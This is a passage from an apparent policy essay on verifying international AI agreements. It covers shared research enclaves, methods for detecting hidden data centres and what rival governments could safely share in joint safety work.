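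None of this would stop a host from openly seizing the enclave. Partners should therefore put into it only what they could bear to lose, or encrypt what they put in so that the host would gain little by taking it. A right to wipe the machines would help, but it would also let an angry partner destroy months of research. Encrypted backups in another country would reduce that danger.

### Computers outside the enclave

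Inspecting an enclave doesn't reveal what the same country is doing elsewhere. A government could show inspectors a well-run enclave in Tennessee while carrying out a forbidden training run in another state, much as Iraq hid nuclear work from inspectors who visited its declared sites.

Baker and colleagues make the gap clear by dividing verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that:

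- models came from the training the host declared
- those models, their data and their code meet the rules
- known data centres have accounted for all their computing
- there are no hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips

Oversight of an enclave can help with the first three tasks at one site. It can't help with the fourth.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that satellite images, electricity use, customs records, financial records and whistleblowers can also help to find hidden computers. Each method has a weakness. A government could put a data centre underground, release its heat into a lake or build it inside a power station. Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make satellites much less useful.

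A full inventory of a country's AI hardware would be better, but Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, thinks one is unlikely soon because no central body exists to demand it. She is more hopeful about a shared database of public information, similar to the one IAEA analysts use, which independent researchers could build without any government's permission. It could include company announcements, patents and shipping records for computer hardware. People running a secret programme would try to leave no such records, so the database would be most useful for finding contradictions in what a country had declared.

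Research on these methods carries a small risk of helping people evade the rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges this risk but judges that the benefits are much greater. That is probably right, because a government able to hide a large data centre can work out most ways to evade the rules itself. States also need time to prepare. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements could become as manageable as those of nuclear arms control, but only if governments prepare extensively first.

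The objection rules out using a single enclave to enforce a worldwide limit on AI training, but it matters much less if the enclave is meant to make one shared project trustworthy. If two governments want to know whether a test was fair and whether either of them copied the model, computers outside the enclave don't affect the answer.

### What rivals could safely share

Even a trustworthy enclave would be useful only if rivals had research they were willing to do together. On one view, they could share safety research only in some areas, because the same knowledge can often make a model both safer and more powerful. Harack and colleagues similarly hold that states could share knowledge about the risks of AI under an agreement today, but only if the sender accepted the danger that the receiver would misuse it.

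That danger depends on what is shared. A warning that a type of safeguard has failed could help every country, although it might also help attackers until developers fix the problem. Methods for running a safety test are fairly safe to share if each side keeps some of its questions secret. Working cyberattacks and detailed answers about pathogens are not safe to share. Companies would also be especially reluctant to let a rival government closely study the internals of an unreleased model.

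Verification is the most promising subject for joint work, because each side needs tools that the other will trust. Harack and colleagues call for open projects to develop them, with rewards for people who find flaws. American and Chinese engineers could start by building a traffic-recording device together and trying to break it on a cluster that held only public models and invented patient records. If they could not agree that the device was safe, they would find out before anyone relied on it to protect real secrets.
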